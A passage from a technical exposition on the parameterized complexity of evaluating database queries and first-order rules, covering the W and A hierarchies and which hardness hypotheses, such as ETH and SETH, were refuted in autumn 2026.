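The same reasoning works for any conjunctive query. If some choice of values makes the query true, each fact has a row with those values. These rows agree on all shared variables, so their points form a clique of size m. Conversely, a clique of size m has exactly one point for each fact. The rows for any two facts agree on the variables they share, so each variable gets a single value, and these values satisfy every fact.

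With N rows, the graph has at most m·N points, and comparing every pair takes polynomial time. The clique has one point per fact, so its size is at most the length of the query. Evaluating conjunctive queries is therefore in W[1], and since it is also W[1]-hard, it is W[1]-complete.

### Length or number of variables

Vardi's work on bounded variables suggested the number of variables, v, as another parameter. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis therefore classified each language twice, once with query length as the parameter and once with v.

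An algorithm that takes $f(v)\cdot n^c$ steps, where $v$ is the number of variables, would be more valuable than one that is FPT only for the length. It would stay fast even on a rule the size of the log, provided the rule used few variables. A query can't have more variables than symbols, so the algorithm would also be FPT for the length, and hardness with the length as the parameter implies hardness with $v$ as the parameter.

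Their results use a series of classes above W[1]. The problem behind all of them is to decide whether setting exactly k inputs of a circuit to "true" makes its output true. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. W[2], W[3] and so on allow circuits of depth 2, 3 and so on. W[SAT] allows Boolean formulas of any depth, and W[P] allows any circuit. Each class contains the ones before it, and the higher the class for which a problem is hard, the less likely the problem is to be FPT. These are the results of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis:

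| Language | Parameter: length of the query | Parameter: number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive queries | W[1]-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Positive queries | W[1]-complete | W[SAT]-hard |
| First-order queries | W[t]-hard for every t | W[P]-hard |

For conjunctive queries, query length and the number of variables hardly differ as parameters if the set of tables is fixed. In a table with r columns, v variables can form at most $v^r$ different facts. If the query names no particular elements and repeats no facts, its length is therefore bounded by a function of v. In this case the problem is W[1]-complete for both parameters.

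Positive queries also allow "or", and here the choice of parameter matters more. A computer can always remove "or" by writing out the alternatives as separate conjunctive queries. A query with ten places that each offer two alternatives becomes 1,024 conjunctive queries, none longer than the original. The number of queries is exponential in the length, but if the length is the parameter, the factor f(k) can absorb it. (This needs a slightly more general kind of reduction, which may ask several questions of the other problem and combine the answers.)

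If v is the parameter, f(v) can't absorb that number, because a positive query with two variables may contain thousands of "or"s. Such a query can encode a large Boolean formula. Take the formula

$$(p_1\vee p_2)\wedge(\neg p_1\vee p_3)$$

and ask whether setting exactly two of $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ to "true" satisfies it. Let the elements of the structure be 1, 2 and 3, and let x and y be the numbers of the two chosen variables. Then "$p_1$" becomes "x = 1 or y = 1", and "not $p_1$" becomes "x differs from 1 and y differs from 1". If equality and difference are tables in the structure, the whole translation is

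$$\begin{aligned}\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(x\neq y&\wedge(x=1\vee y=1\vee x=2\vee y=2)\\&\wedge((x\neq1\wedge y\neq1)\vee x=3\vee y=3)\big)\end{aligned}$$

It is true, for instance, when x = 2 and y = 3. A formula with a million symbols would give a query with millions of symbols, but the query would still have only two variables if the question were about two true inputs.

For first-order queries, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis made the circuit itself the data. Its gates and inputs are the elements, and a table Feeds contains (y, x) if y feeds into x. The circuits have alternating layers of "or" and "and" gates, with an "or" gate as the output, and no "not" gates. The variables $x_1$ to $x_k$ stand for the inputs set to "true". An "or" gate x in the bottom layer is on if one of these inputs feeds it:

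$$\theta_0(x)=\text{Feeds}(x_1,x)\vee\cdots\vee\text{Feeds}(x_k,x)$$

An "or" gate higher up is on if some "and" gate y feeds it and every gate that feeds y is on:

$$\theta_i(x)=\exists y\,\big(\text{Feeds}(y,x)\wedge\forall x\,(\text{Feeds}(x,y)\rightarrow\theta_{i-1}(x))\big)$$

The query is true exactly when some choice of $x_1$ to $x_k$ turns on the output gate. It reuses x and y in every layer, so it has only k + 2 variables however deep the circuit is. Each pair of layers adds the same few symbols to the query.

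For circuits of a fixed depth, the length of the specification depends only on k, so the problem is W[t]-hard for every t when the length is the parameter. If the depth can grow, the length grows with the circuit and the translation is no longer a reduction for that parameter. But the number of variables v is still k + 2, so the problem is W[P]-hard when v is the parameter.

Downey, Fellows and Taylor proved that evaluating first-order queries, with query length as the parameter, is complete for AW[\*], which contains every W[t]. For queries without negation, they too proved W[1]-completeness. In the abstract of the 1999 journal version of their paper, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis conclude that the evidence against a fixed exponent is stronger for more expressive query languages.

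### What W[1]-hardness rules out

If FPT and W[1] differ, no algorithm evaluates conjunctive queries of every length k in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$. This holds however large the constant c is and however fast the computable function f grows.

This implies nothing about any single query because, as *Lower Bounds for Conjunctive Query Evaluation* points out, parameterized complexity applies only to classes of queries. For example, the middleman query has three variables, and three nested loops over a million accounts could take 32 years. But if the table has m rows, algorithms can answer the query in about $m^{3/2}$ steps, which is a billion steps for a million payments.

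A simple way to get close to this is to treat busy accounts separately. Call an account busy if it appears in more than 1,000 of the million rows. There are fewer than 2,000 busy accounts, because the rows have only two million places for accounts. The program searches for the middleman y in two stages:

- If y is not busy, the program goes through every payment from x to y and follows it with each of y's payments to some z. There are at most 1,000 of these, so it checks at most a billion combinations for a direct payment from x to z.
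- If y is busy, the program goes through every direct payment from x to z and tries each of the busy accounts as y. That is at most two billion combinations.

The whole search takes a few seconds, if the program can look up any payment in one step.

The exponent still grows for larger groups. Marx's general bound on the time to evaluate a conjunctive query is about $m^{k/2}$ for k accounts that all paid one another. With a million rows and a billion steps a second, the bound comes to about 17 minutes for four accounts, 12 days for five and 32 years for six. W[1]-hardness therefore doesn't matter to an auditor who only looks for groups of four.

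The exponent might also grow much more slowly than k. Marx notes that, as far as anyone knows, clique could have an algorithm that takes $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps, or even one whose exponent grows with the logarithm of k, even if FPT and W[1] differ. At $n^{\sqrt{k}}$, a search for nine accounts would take no more steps than three nested loops. The reductions are too coarse to rule this out. Going from clique to query turns 10 accounts into 45 facts, so on these queries even plain nested loops have an exponent that grows only like the square root of the number of facts.

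Real data can be easier than the worst case. If no account has exchanged payments with more than 20 others, each account has at most 4,845 possible sets of four partners. A search of a million accounts for groups of five then examines fewer than five billion sets, which takes seconds or minutes instead of trillions of years. *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* points out that people always know more about a real input than its size. They usually know something about its structure, which an algorithm can use.

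Some kinds of rules can also be easy to check. The hard queries above have a fact for every pair of variables, and few rules that people write have that form. The question about a chain of k copies needs only three variables for any k. Grohe and colleagues prove that evaluating certain families of conjunctive queries is FPT because of how their facts connect the variables, even though evaluating conjunctive queries in general is W[1]-complete.

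### A measure for short rules and large data

Grohe and colleagues argue that fixed-parameter tractability suits query evaluation better than combined or data complexity does. They object to the older measures for much the same reasons as Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, and add that a running time of $n^k$ is not feasible even for a query of length 10.

An algorithm that is exponential in the length of the query can be faster than one that is polynomial in both inputs. Arenas and colleagues compare running times of $2^k\cdot n$ and $k\cdot n^2$, where $k$ is the length of the query and $n$ is the size of the data. When $n$ is one million, the exponential algorithm is faster for every $k$ up to 24.

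Grohe and colleagues also caution that fixed-parameter tractability is only another mathematical abstraction of what is practical. The definition only requires f(k) to be computable, so an algorithm that takes $2^{2^k}\cdot n$ steps is FPT. On a million entries, at a billion steps per second, it would take about a minute for k = 4, 50 days for k = 5 and nearly 600 million years for k = 6. Three nested loops over the same entries would take 32 years.

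## Specifications that alternate between "some" and "every"

A conjunctive query only tests whether certain elements exist. The approval rule for deletions also contains "every", as do many rules about what a program must always do. A rule that switches between "some" and "every" is probably harder to check than a conjunctive query of the same length, and each further switch probably makes it even harder.

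### Covering a log with k approvals

Suppose one approval can cover many actions, such as all changes to a folder. An auditor wants to know whether k approvals are enough to cover every action in the log that needed one. Let the table Action list the actions that needed approval, and let Covers contain (x, y) if approval x covers action y. The question is then

$$\exists x_1\cdots\exists x_k\,\forall y\,\big(\text{Action}(y)\rightarrow(\text{Covers}(x_1,y)\vee\cdots\vee\text{Covers}(x_k,y))\big)$$

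Several variables may stand for the same approval, so the formula means "at most k approvals". Take a log with four approvals and six actions:

| Approval | Actions it covers |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 1, 2, 5 |
| R | 3, 4, 6 |
| S | 5, 6 |

The formula is true for k = 2, because P and S together cover all six actions, and so do Q and R. It is false for k = 1.

The obvious method tries every set of k approvals and goes through all the actions for each set. With 1,000 approvals, a million actions and a billion steps a second, this takes about 46 hours for k = 3, 16 months for k = 4 and 260 years for k = 5.

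The auditor's problem is a version of dominating set, a standard graph problem. A dominating set is a set of points such that every other point has a line to at least one of them. *Model-Checking Problems as a Basis for Parameterized Intractability* (Flum and Grohe, 2005) expresses "there is a dominating set of size k" with the same pattern of quantifiers, k "some" quantifiers followed by one "every". To turn a graph into a log, let each point be both an approval and an action, and let each approval cover the action at its own point and at every point it has a line to. Then k approvals can cover all the actions exactly when the graph has a dominating set of at most k points.

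A translation in the other direction also exists. If some action has no approval at all, the answer is no. Otherwise, draw a point for each approval and each action, a line between every two approvals, and a line from each approval to each action it covers. Any k approvals that cover all the actions form a dominating set. Conversely, a dominating set might contain some of the action points, but we can swap each one for an approval that covers it. Nothing is lost, because the action point had lines only to approvals, and the new approval has lines to all the other approvals and to that action. Both translations keep k the same, so the two problems are equally hard. (In *Lecture 4* (2026), a set of slides on parameterized complexity, Grabmayer lists this equivalence with the auditor's problem under its usual name, hitting set.)

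### Why covering is harder than clique

The classes W[1], W[2] and so on come from the problem of setting exactly k inputs of a circuit to "true" so that its output is true. For the auditor's question, the circuit has an input for each approval. Each action has an "or" gate, which is true if at least one of the chosen approvals covers that action, and a single "and" gate takes all the "or" gates as inputs. The circuit has depth 2, so the problem is in W[2].

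A circuit for clique is similar. It has an input for each point, a gate for each pair of points not joined by a line, and one "and" gate that takes the outputs of all the pair gates. A pair gate is on unless both its points are chosen. It has only two inputs, while the "or" gate for an action may have thousands. W[1] allows small gates, but at most one gate with unlimited inputs on any path through the circuit, and covering needs two.

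Downey and Fellows proved that dominating set is complete for W[2], as clique is for W[1]. In *Descriptive Complexity and the W Hierarchy* (1998), Downey, Fellows and Regan call dominating set "apparently harder" than clique for this reason. "Apparently" is necessary because nobody has proved that W[1] and W[2] differ.

The difference also appears when someone checks a proposed answer. An auditor can confirm that five accounts all paid one another by looking up ten pairs, however many accounts there are, but has to go through every action to confirm that five approvals cover every action. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability, Definability, and Model Checking* (Flum and Grohe, 2001) cites a theorem that is consistent with this difference. Deciding whether a Turing machine that can make guesses can accept within k steps is W[1]-complete. Such a machine has to guess an answer and check it within k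 steps, so it has no time to go through all the data.

### A formula as a game

Now suppose the company worries that someone might revoke an approval. It wants to choose two approvals in advance so that, whichever approval someone revokes, adding one replacement is enough to cover every action:

$$\begin{aligned}\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y\,\exists z\,\forall a\,\big(z\neq y\wedge(\text{Action}(a)\rightarrow(&\text{Covers}(z,a)\vee(x_1\neq y\wedge\text{Covers}(x_1,a))\\&\vee(x_2\neq y\wedge\text{Covers}(x_2,a))))\big)\end{aligned}$$

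Formulas like this are easier to read as a game between a claimant, who says the formula is true, and an objector, who denies it. The claimant chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$, the objector revokes $y$, the claimant chooses the replacement $z$, and the objector names an action $a$ that might have no cover.

In the log with approvals P, Q, R and S, the claimant loses by starting with P and S, although together they cover every action. The objector revokes P, and no other single approval covers all of actions 1 to 4. Starting with Q and R also loses, because the objector revokes Q and no single replacement covers actions 1, 2 and 5. The claimant can win by starting with P and Q, even though they leave action 6 uncovered. If the objector revokes P or S, the claimant adds R. If the objector revokes Q or R, the claimant adds S.

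Any first-order formula defines such a game. Before play, every "not" is moved inward until it stands directly in front of a fact, which takes linear time. The claimant chooses an element at each "some" and a side at each "or", and the objector does the same at each "every" and "and", respectively. The game ends at a single fact or its negation, and the claimant wins if that statement is true.

Logicians call this a Hintikka game. The claimant has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, a standard result stated in *FO Model Checking on Posets of Bounded Width* (2015). The proof works up from the smallest parts of the formula. If a true formula starts with "some x", the claimant can choose an x that makes the rest true, and if it starts with "every x", the rest is true whatever the objector chooses. If the formula is false, the objector can keep the rest false in the same way.

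### Counting the rounds

A block is a run of quantifiers of the same kind, so each block is one player's turn. Flum and Grohe's 2001 paper sorts first-order formulas by their number of blocks. The class A[t] contains the problems that have a parameterized reduction to checking formulas with t blocks, starting with "some", where each block can have any length. (They first defined A[t] with Turing machines on which two opposing players make the choices, and then proved that the definitions agree.)

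W[t] has a similar description, but only the first block can have any length, and each later block has a single quantifier. Allowing later blocks of some fixed length would give the same class. For example, "every $y_1$, every $y_2$" becomes a single "every" if we add a new element to the structure for each pair of old ones, which roughly squares the structure's size. For a block whose length l grows with the rule, the same method would need $n^l$ new elements, too many for a parameterized reduction.

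| Class | Form of the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W[1] = A[1] | some $x_1\ldots x_k$ | k accounts that all paid one another |
| W[2] | some $x_1\ldots x_k$, every y | k approvals that cover every action |
| A[2] | some $x_1\ldots x_k$, every $y_1\ldots y_l$ | k accounts that include a member of every group of l accounts that all paid one another |
| W[4] | some $x_1\ldots x_k$, every y, some z, every a | k approvals that survive one revocation with one replacement |
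| A[4] | four blocks of any length | k approvals that survive l revocations with m replacements |

Every W[t] is contained in A[t]. Flum and Grohe left open whether they are equal for t of 2 or more, and gave the problem in the A[2] row as a test case. They knew that this problem is in A[2] but did not know whether it is in W[2]. An investigator could use it to choose k accounts to freeze so that no group of l stays intact.

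In ordinary complexity theory, only alternating quantifiers create new levels of difficulty. Flum and Grohe (2005) point out that in parameterized complexity, alternating quantifiers produce the successive A classes, while alternating layers of "and" and "or" gates produce the successive W classes.

### No fixed number of rounds

AW[\*] is the class for rules with any number of blocks. Its defining game uses a Boolean formula α whose variables are switches, all off at the start. The switches are in groups $I_1,\ldots,I_\ell$. The claimant turns on exactly $k_1$ switches in $I_1$, the objector turns on exactly $k_2$ in $I_2$, and they continue in turn. The claimant wins if α is true at the end. Writing $S_i$ for the switches chosen in round i, the question is whether

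$$\exists S_1\,\forall S_2\,\exists S_3\cdots\;\alpha\text{ is true when exactly the switches in }S_1\cup\cdots\cup S_\ell\text{ are on}$$

The parameter is the list $k_1,\ldots,k_\ell$. The number of rounds can vary between inputs, but more rounds mean a larger parameter. The depth of α must stay below a constant d that is the same for all inputs. A problem is in AW[\*] if it has a parameterized reduction to this game for some d.

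Downey, Fellows and Taylor proved that first-order model checking is complete for AW[\*] when the parameter is the length of the formula. The proof below follows Flum and Grohe's 2005 paper.

To show that model checking is in AW[\*], we turn a rule and a log into a game. We first rewrite the rule so that it ends with a "some" block and a list of facts joined by "and", each about at most two variables. For tables with more than two columns, we do this by adding a new element for each row and linking it to the elements in that row. Each switch in the game stands for a statement such as "x is entry 17", so a rule with five variables and a log of a million entries give five million switches. Each block of the rule becomes a group of switches, and the player has to turn on as many of them as the block has variables. The formula α then rules out every pair of values that violates one of the facts.

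Either player could cheat by giving one variable two values and another none. Cheating never helps, because α is false if the claimant cheats and true if only the objector does. If neither player cheats, every variable has exactly one value and the game is the same as the Hintikka game.

To prove hardness, we turn a game into a rule. The switches and gates of α become the elements of the structure. In the rule, the claimant first chooses $k_1$ different switches from the first group, then the objector chooses $k_2$ from the second, and so on. The rule ends by evaluating α layer by layer, using "some" for "or" gates and "every" for "and" gates, as in Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's translation of circuits. Since α has depth at most d, the length of this last part depends only on d and the number of chosen switches.

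Each layer of gates has become another move in the game. Because the number of rounds has no fixed limit, the extra moves do not lead to a larger class, so allowing α only one layer of large gates gives the same class as allowing any fixed number of layers.

Flum and Grohe show that the problem remains AW[\*]-complete even if the log is restricted to an ordinary graph, with a single table of lines between points.

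### "Every" makes the difference

Evaluating positive (or monotone) queries, which have no "not" or "every", is only W[1]-complete, as Downey, Fellows and Taylor proved. Earlier definitions of W[1] allowed only circuits of constant depth, but a query of length k can nest "and" and "or" to a depth that grows with k. Their proof showed that the class stays the same if circuit depth may grow with k, as long as each path still has at most one large gate.

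Allowing "not" in front of facts does not make the problem harder. Flum and Grohe prove that on graphs, checking formulas whose only quantifiers are "some" is still W[1]-complete with this addition. The computer can make a table of the missing lines and treat "no line between x and y" as an ordinary fact. "Not" adds something new only in front of a quantifier, where it can turn "some" into "every". For example, "there is no x without an approval" means "every x has an approval".

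### From FPT to XP

A parameterized problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time $n^{f(k)}$, where f is a computable function. For each k the time is polynomial, but the exponent may grow with k. Nested loops put first-order model checking in XP, and every problem in AW[\*] reduces to it, so the order is

$$\text{FPT}\subseteq W[1]\subseteq W[2]\subseteq\cdots\subseteq AW[*]\subseteq\text{XP}$$

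Each A[t] lies between W[t] and AW[\*], and all of these classes lie between FPT and XP. FPT and XP are provably different, and Vardi's fixpoint queries are an example of the difference. At least one inclusion in the chain from FPT to XP must therefore be strict, but nobody knows which.

Some problems are probably outside XP. Grabmayer's example is colouring a graph with k colours, which is NP-complete for k = 3. An algorithm with running time $n^{f(k)}$ would solve it in polynomial time for three colours, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. First-order rules are easier, since checking a rule of any fixed length takes polynomial time.

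### What AW[\*]-completeness adds in practice

The estimate for bottom-up evaluation depends only on the formula's length and width and the size of the log, whether or not the quantifiers alternate, so AW[\*]-completeness doesn't make any particular rule slower to check.

But AW[\*]-completeness is stronger evidence that no general FPT algorithm exists. An FPT algorithm for conjunctive queries would make W[1] equal FPT, but as far as anyone knows, covering a log with k approvals could still be intractable. An FPT algorithm for all first-order rules would make every class up to AW[\*] equal FPT.

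Few rules that people write come near the top of these classes. *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* notes that the queries people ask tend to have low logical complexity. The approval rule for deletions, for example, has one "every" and one "some". But a single switch is enough for W[2]-hardness if the first block can be long, as the auditor's question shows.

Alternation also affects how hard it is to prove a "yes" answer. For the download-run-delete pattern, the proof is three log entries, and checking them takes a few lookups. For the auditor's question, the proof is a list of k approvals, but checking it takes a pass over all the actions. For the revocation rule, the proof must name the first two approvals and a replacement for each possible revocation, which could mean a million replacements on a million-entry log. With a second revocation and a second replacement, the proof could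 need $10^{12}$ replacements.

A single play of the game is short, but it reliably shows whether the specification holds only if both players play well. This is a concern for proposals to oversee AI through debate. Evidence that a specification is false is sometimes easier to give. If the deletion rule is false, the objector can name one deletion that has no valid approval. Checking that claim takes one pass over the log, about a millisecond for a million entries.

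## Which hardness results still stand after autumn 2026

Each hardness result in the last three sections combines a translation, such as the one that turns a search for a clique into a conjunctive query, with an assumption that the problem being translated has no fast algorithm. The translations are theorems, so no later discovery can undo them. In October and November 2026, AI systems found algorithms that disproved several widely used assumptions of this kind, but not the ones behind the completeness results described so far.

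| Assumption | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P differs from NP | Polynomial time for conjunctive queries when query and data both grow | Open |
| P differs from PSPACE | The same for first-order formulas | Open |
| FPT differs from W[1] | Time $f(k)\cdot n^c$ for conjunctive queries of length k | Open |
| FPT differs from AW[\*] | The same for first-order formulas | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | For cliques of size k, an exponent that grows more slowly than k | False (October 2026) |
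| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) | Small savings over exhaustive search for many problems | False (October 2026) |
| Hyperclique Hypothesis | Shortcuts for yes/no questions about certain joins of wide tables | False (November 2026) |

A few lower bounds need no unproven assumption. One is Vardi's theorem that some fixpoint queries take about $n^k$ steps. Another is from Rossman's *On the Constant-Depth Complexity of k-Clique*, which proves that constant-depth circuits, the kind used to show that first-order queries are in AC0, need more than $n^{k/4}$ gates to find a clique of size k in a large graph. For k = 12 that is more than $n^3$ gates, and the exponent is the same for any constant depth.

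### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of at most three true-or-false variables or their negations, joined by "or". The question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Trying every setting of $v$ variables takes about $2^v$ steps.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on v variables in time $2^{cv}$. SETH is the stronger assumption that, for every ε > 0, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)v}$.

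On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation of ETH, whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. Both companies also wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms, for any fixed clause length, as

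$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}$$

The fraction $\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v}$ tends to zero, so for every $c > 0$ the algorithms run faster than $2^{cv}$ once $v$ is large enough. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.97 at a million variables and still about 0.31 at $2^{1024}$ variables.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every setting of the variables. The version with the best bound tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does the same on all inputs with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables, so neither version improves on exhaustive search for any input that fits in a computer's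 memory.

### The bound that clique lost

If FPT and W[1] differ, the running time for finding a clique of size k in an n-vertex graph must have k in the exponent of n, but that exponent could still be as small as $\sqrt{k}$. ETH ruled this out, because it implied that no algorithm finds such a clique in time $f(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$, where $o(k)$ stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than k.

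The proof reduces 3-SAT to clique. It divides a formula's s clauses into k groups of s/k. Each group mentions at most 3s/k variables, which have at most $2^{3s/k}$ settings. The graph has a vertex for each setting that satisfies all the clauses in its group, and an edge between two vertices from different groups if their settings agree on every variable they share. A clique of size k has one vertex from each group, and its settings combine into one that satisfies the whole formula.

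The graph has at most $k\cdot2^{3s/k}$ points, so an algorithm for clique that takes $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps would solve 3-SAT in about $2^{3s/\sqrt{k}}$ steps, times a factor that depends only on k. The exponent is s/10 for k = 900 and s/100 for k = 90,000, and it falls below any fixed fraction of s as k grows. Such an algorithm would have contradicted ETH, because a standard lemma reduces 3-SAT to formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Since ETH no longer stands, this argument does not rule the algorithm out.

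However, nobody has found an $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ algorithm for clique. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of ETH and SETH can be true even though both hypotheses are false. The lower bound for clique no longer has a proof, but someone may find a new one.

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Stefan Szeider proposed a new assumption that would supply one. It concerns a graph whose points are arranged in a grid with g rows and g columns, and the problem is to decide whether some clique has one point in every row. There are $g^g=2^{g\log g}$ ways to choose one point per row. Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis, named after the sides of the grid, is that no deterministic algorithm solves this problem in time $2^{o(g\log g)}$. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under $FPT \neq W[1]$* reports that this hypothesis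 restores the lost bound for clique in full.

A grid with 100 rows of 100 points shows why. We can split the rows into ten groups of ten, so each group has $100^{10}=10^{20}$ ways to choose one point per row. We then build a new graph with a point for each choice that is itself a clique, and connect two points from different groups if their choices together form a clique. The grid has a clique with one point in every row exactly when the new graph has a clique of size 10. Trying every combination takes $10^{200}$ steps, but an $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ algorithm, where n is the number of points in the new graph and k is the clique size, would take only about $10^{66}$. If k grows slowly enough with the grid, such savings would refute the hypothesis.

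The new algorithms for 3-SAT do not refute Szeider's hypothesis because, as Molter explains, the direct ways of writing a grid as a formula use either clauses of growing length or too many variables. But the hypothesis is recent and was made to fill a gap, and researchers have had only weeks to try to refute it.

Brunner and colleagues prefer to return to an older hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. According to this hypothesis, for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides all formulas of length L, with clauses of any length, in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The algorithms that refuted ETH save too little time to refute it, because $v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v}$ eventually exceeds $v^c$ for every fixed $c < 1$. Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with v variables, and that many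 bounds that used to rest on ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

For the grid problem, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out time $2^{g^{0.99}}$ but not time $2^g$. A $2^g$-time algorithm would refute Szeider's hypothesis, so the older Satisfiability Hypothesis can't simply replace it.

### Why clique is still hard

ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removed one argument for believing that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. The refutation made M[1], a subclass of W[1], fixed-parameter tractable, but it did not supply a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique.

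The standard problem for M[1] is a version of 3-SAT with parameter k, in which the input has length N and the formula has at most k · log N variables. The input can be padded with meaningless symbols to reach length N. Trying every assignment takes $2^{k\log N}=N^k$ steps, so k is in the exponent, as it is with k nested loops.

The new algorithms take k out of it. Write their running time as $2^{h(v)}$, leaving aside a fixed power of N. From the formula for h, a computer can work out a cutoff T(k) such that $h(v)\le v/k$ whenever v is at least T(k). Then there are two cases:

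- If the formula has at least T(k) variables, the time is at most $2^{v/k}\le2^{\log N}=N$.
- If it has fewer, trying every setting takes at most $2^{T(k)}$ steps, which depends only on k.

The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, and FPT = M[1]. Molter shows that FPT differs from M[1] if and only if no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time with a computable cutoff of this kind.

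A version of the reduction from 3-SAT to clique shows that M[1] lies inside W[1], the class of problems that reduce to clique. If the two classes were equal, clique would now be fixed-parameter tractable too, but nobody knows how to reduce clique to the problem that defines M[1].

The obvious attempt fails because the formula can need too many clauses, and they are too long. Describing ten points in a graph of a million takes only 200 variables, 20 for the number of each point. But the formula must also rule out every pair of points that have no line between them, using clauses like "the first point is not number 17 or the second is not number 523", each of which contains 40 variables or negated variables. With 45 pairs of positions and about $10^{12}$ ordered pairs of points, there could be 45 trillion clauses. The algorithms that refuted ETH need clauses of a fixed length, but these get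 longer as the graph grows. Splitting them into clauses of length three would add trillions of new variables.

An equally good algorithm for clauses of any length, one that decides such formulas in subexponential time with a computable cutoff, would show that FPT equals W[1]. Molter lists this as a consequence of earlier work by Liming Cai and David Juedes. So the belief that short rules are hard to check now depends on a difference between short and long clauses that did not matter under ETH.

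### First-order rules after SETH

Long clauses also explain what happened to a well-known bound for first-order logic. Ryan Williams showed in 2014 that an algorithm can check a formula with q quantifiers, all at the front, on a graph of n points in time about $n^{q-1}$ if q is at least 9. He also argued that the exponent q − 1 is the best possible. People usually say this lower bound rests on SETH, which is false.

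But the lower bound for first-order formulas needs only a weaker assumption than SETH, namely that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas with v variables and m clauses of any length in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)v}$ times a fixed power of m. Brunner and colleagues note that this assumption is still open, since the new algorithms need a fixed clause length.

The auditor's covering problem from the previous section shows how such a bound works. We divide the variables of a 60-variable formula into three groups of 20, so each group has $2^{20}$ settings, about a million. Each setting becomes an approval and each clause an action, and an approval covers an action if the setting satisfies the clause. We also add one action per group that only that group's approvals cover, so an auditor limited to three approvals must choose one from each group. Three approvals can then cover every action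 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Trying all combinations takes $2^{60}$ steps.

With k groups, there are $n=k\cdot2^{v/k}$ approvals. Ignoring factors that are a fixed power of the number of actions, an algorithm that covered the actions in $n^{k-\varepsilon}$ steps would decide the formula in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/k)v}$ steps, which would refute the premise. The auditor's rule has k "some" quantifiers and one "every", so q is k + 1 and the required exponent, k, is q − 1.

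### The best exponents for clique

The fastest algorithms for clique use matrix multiplication. An n-by-n table can represent a graph with n points, where each entry is 1 if a line joins the two corresponding points and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives, for every pair of points, the number of points joined to both. If two joined points share a neighbour, the three form a clique of size 3.

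Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes about $n^3$ steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest exponent that algorithms can approach. *The Role of Regularity in (Hyper-)Clique Detection* (2025) gives the bound ω < 2.372. According to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026), OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4 in 2026.

Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak extended the method to larger cliques in 1985. To find a clique of size 6, they build a new graph with one vertex for each edge of the original, and connect two vertices if the four endpoints of their edges form a clique. A triangle in the new graph then corresponds to a clique of size 6 in the original. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) uses this construction to refute similar hypotheses about the minimum-weight or maximum-weight clique in a weighted graph.

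For any k divisible by 3, the new graph has at most $n^{k/3}$ points, so the search takes about $n^{\omega k/3}$ steps, which is at most $n^{3k/4}$ with ω at most 9/4. At a billion steps a second, finding six accounts among a thousand that all paid one another would take about $3\cdot10^{13}$ steps, or nine hours, compared with 32 years for using six nested loops to try every set. These estimates leave out constant factors, which are usually very large for the methods with the best exponents.

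*Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020) states the conjecture that this method is essentially the best possible, meaning that no algorithm takes $f(k)\cdot n^{(\omega/3-\varepsilon)k+c}$ steps for any constants c and ε > 0. In November 2026, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted it in *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. Their algorithm only improves the constant that multiplies k in the exponent, which is now below ω/3 for large k. Brunner and colleagues observe that on k×k grids the new algorithm also improves only a constant in the exponent, so it doesn't threaten Szeider's hypothesis or bring the exponent close to $\sqrt{k}$.

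The construction also led to a small improvement for computers with little memory. The method of Nešetřil and Poljak stores enormous tables, while nested loops store only the current points. *Counting $6$-Cliques in $O(n^{5.97})$ time and $O(\log n)$ space* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses about as much memory as the loops but takes $n^{k-0.03}$ steps instead of $n^k$, for k of 6 or more. On a million points, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.5.

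Fischer notes that the hypotheses refuted that autumn were all refuted by algebraic algorithms, which add, subtract and multiply numbers so that unwanted terms cancel. Researchers still use the hypothesis that no "combinatorial" algorithm finds a clique of size k in $n^{k-\varepsilon}$ steps, for any ε > 0. "Combinatorial" is a loose term for algorithms that avoid such cancellation. *Separations Between Submodular-Like Graph Widths* (2026) relies on this hypothesis for lower bounds on counting copies of a pattern in a graph.

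### Joins of wide tables

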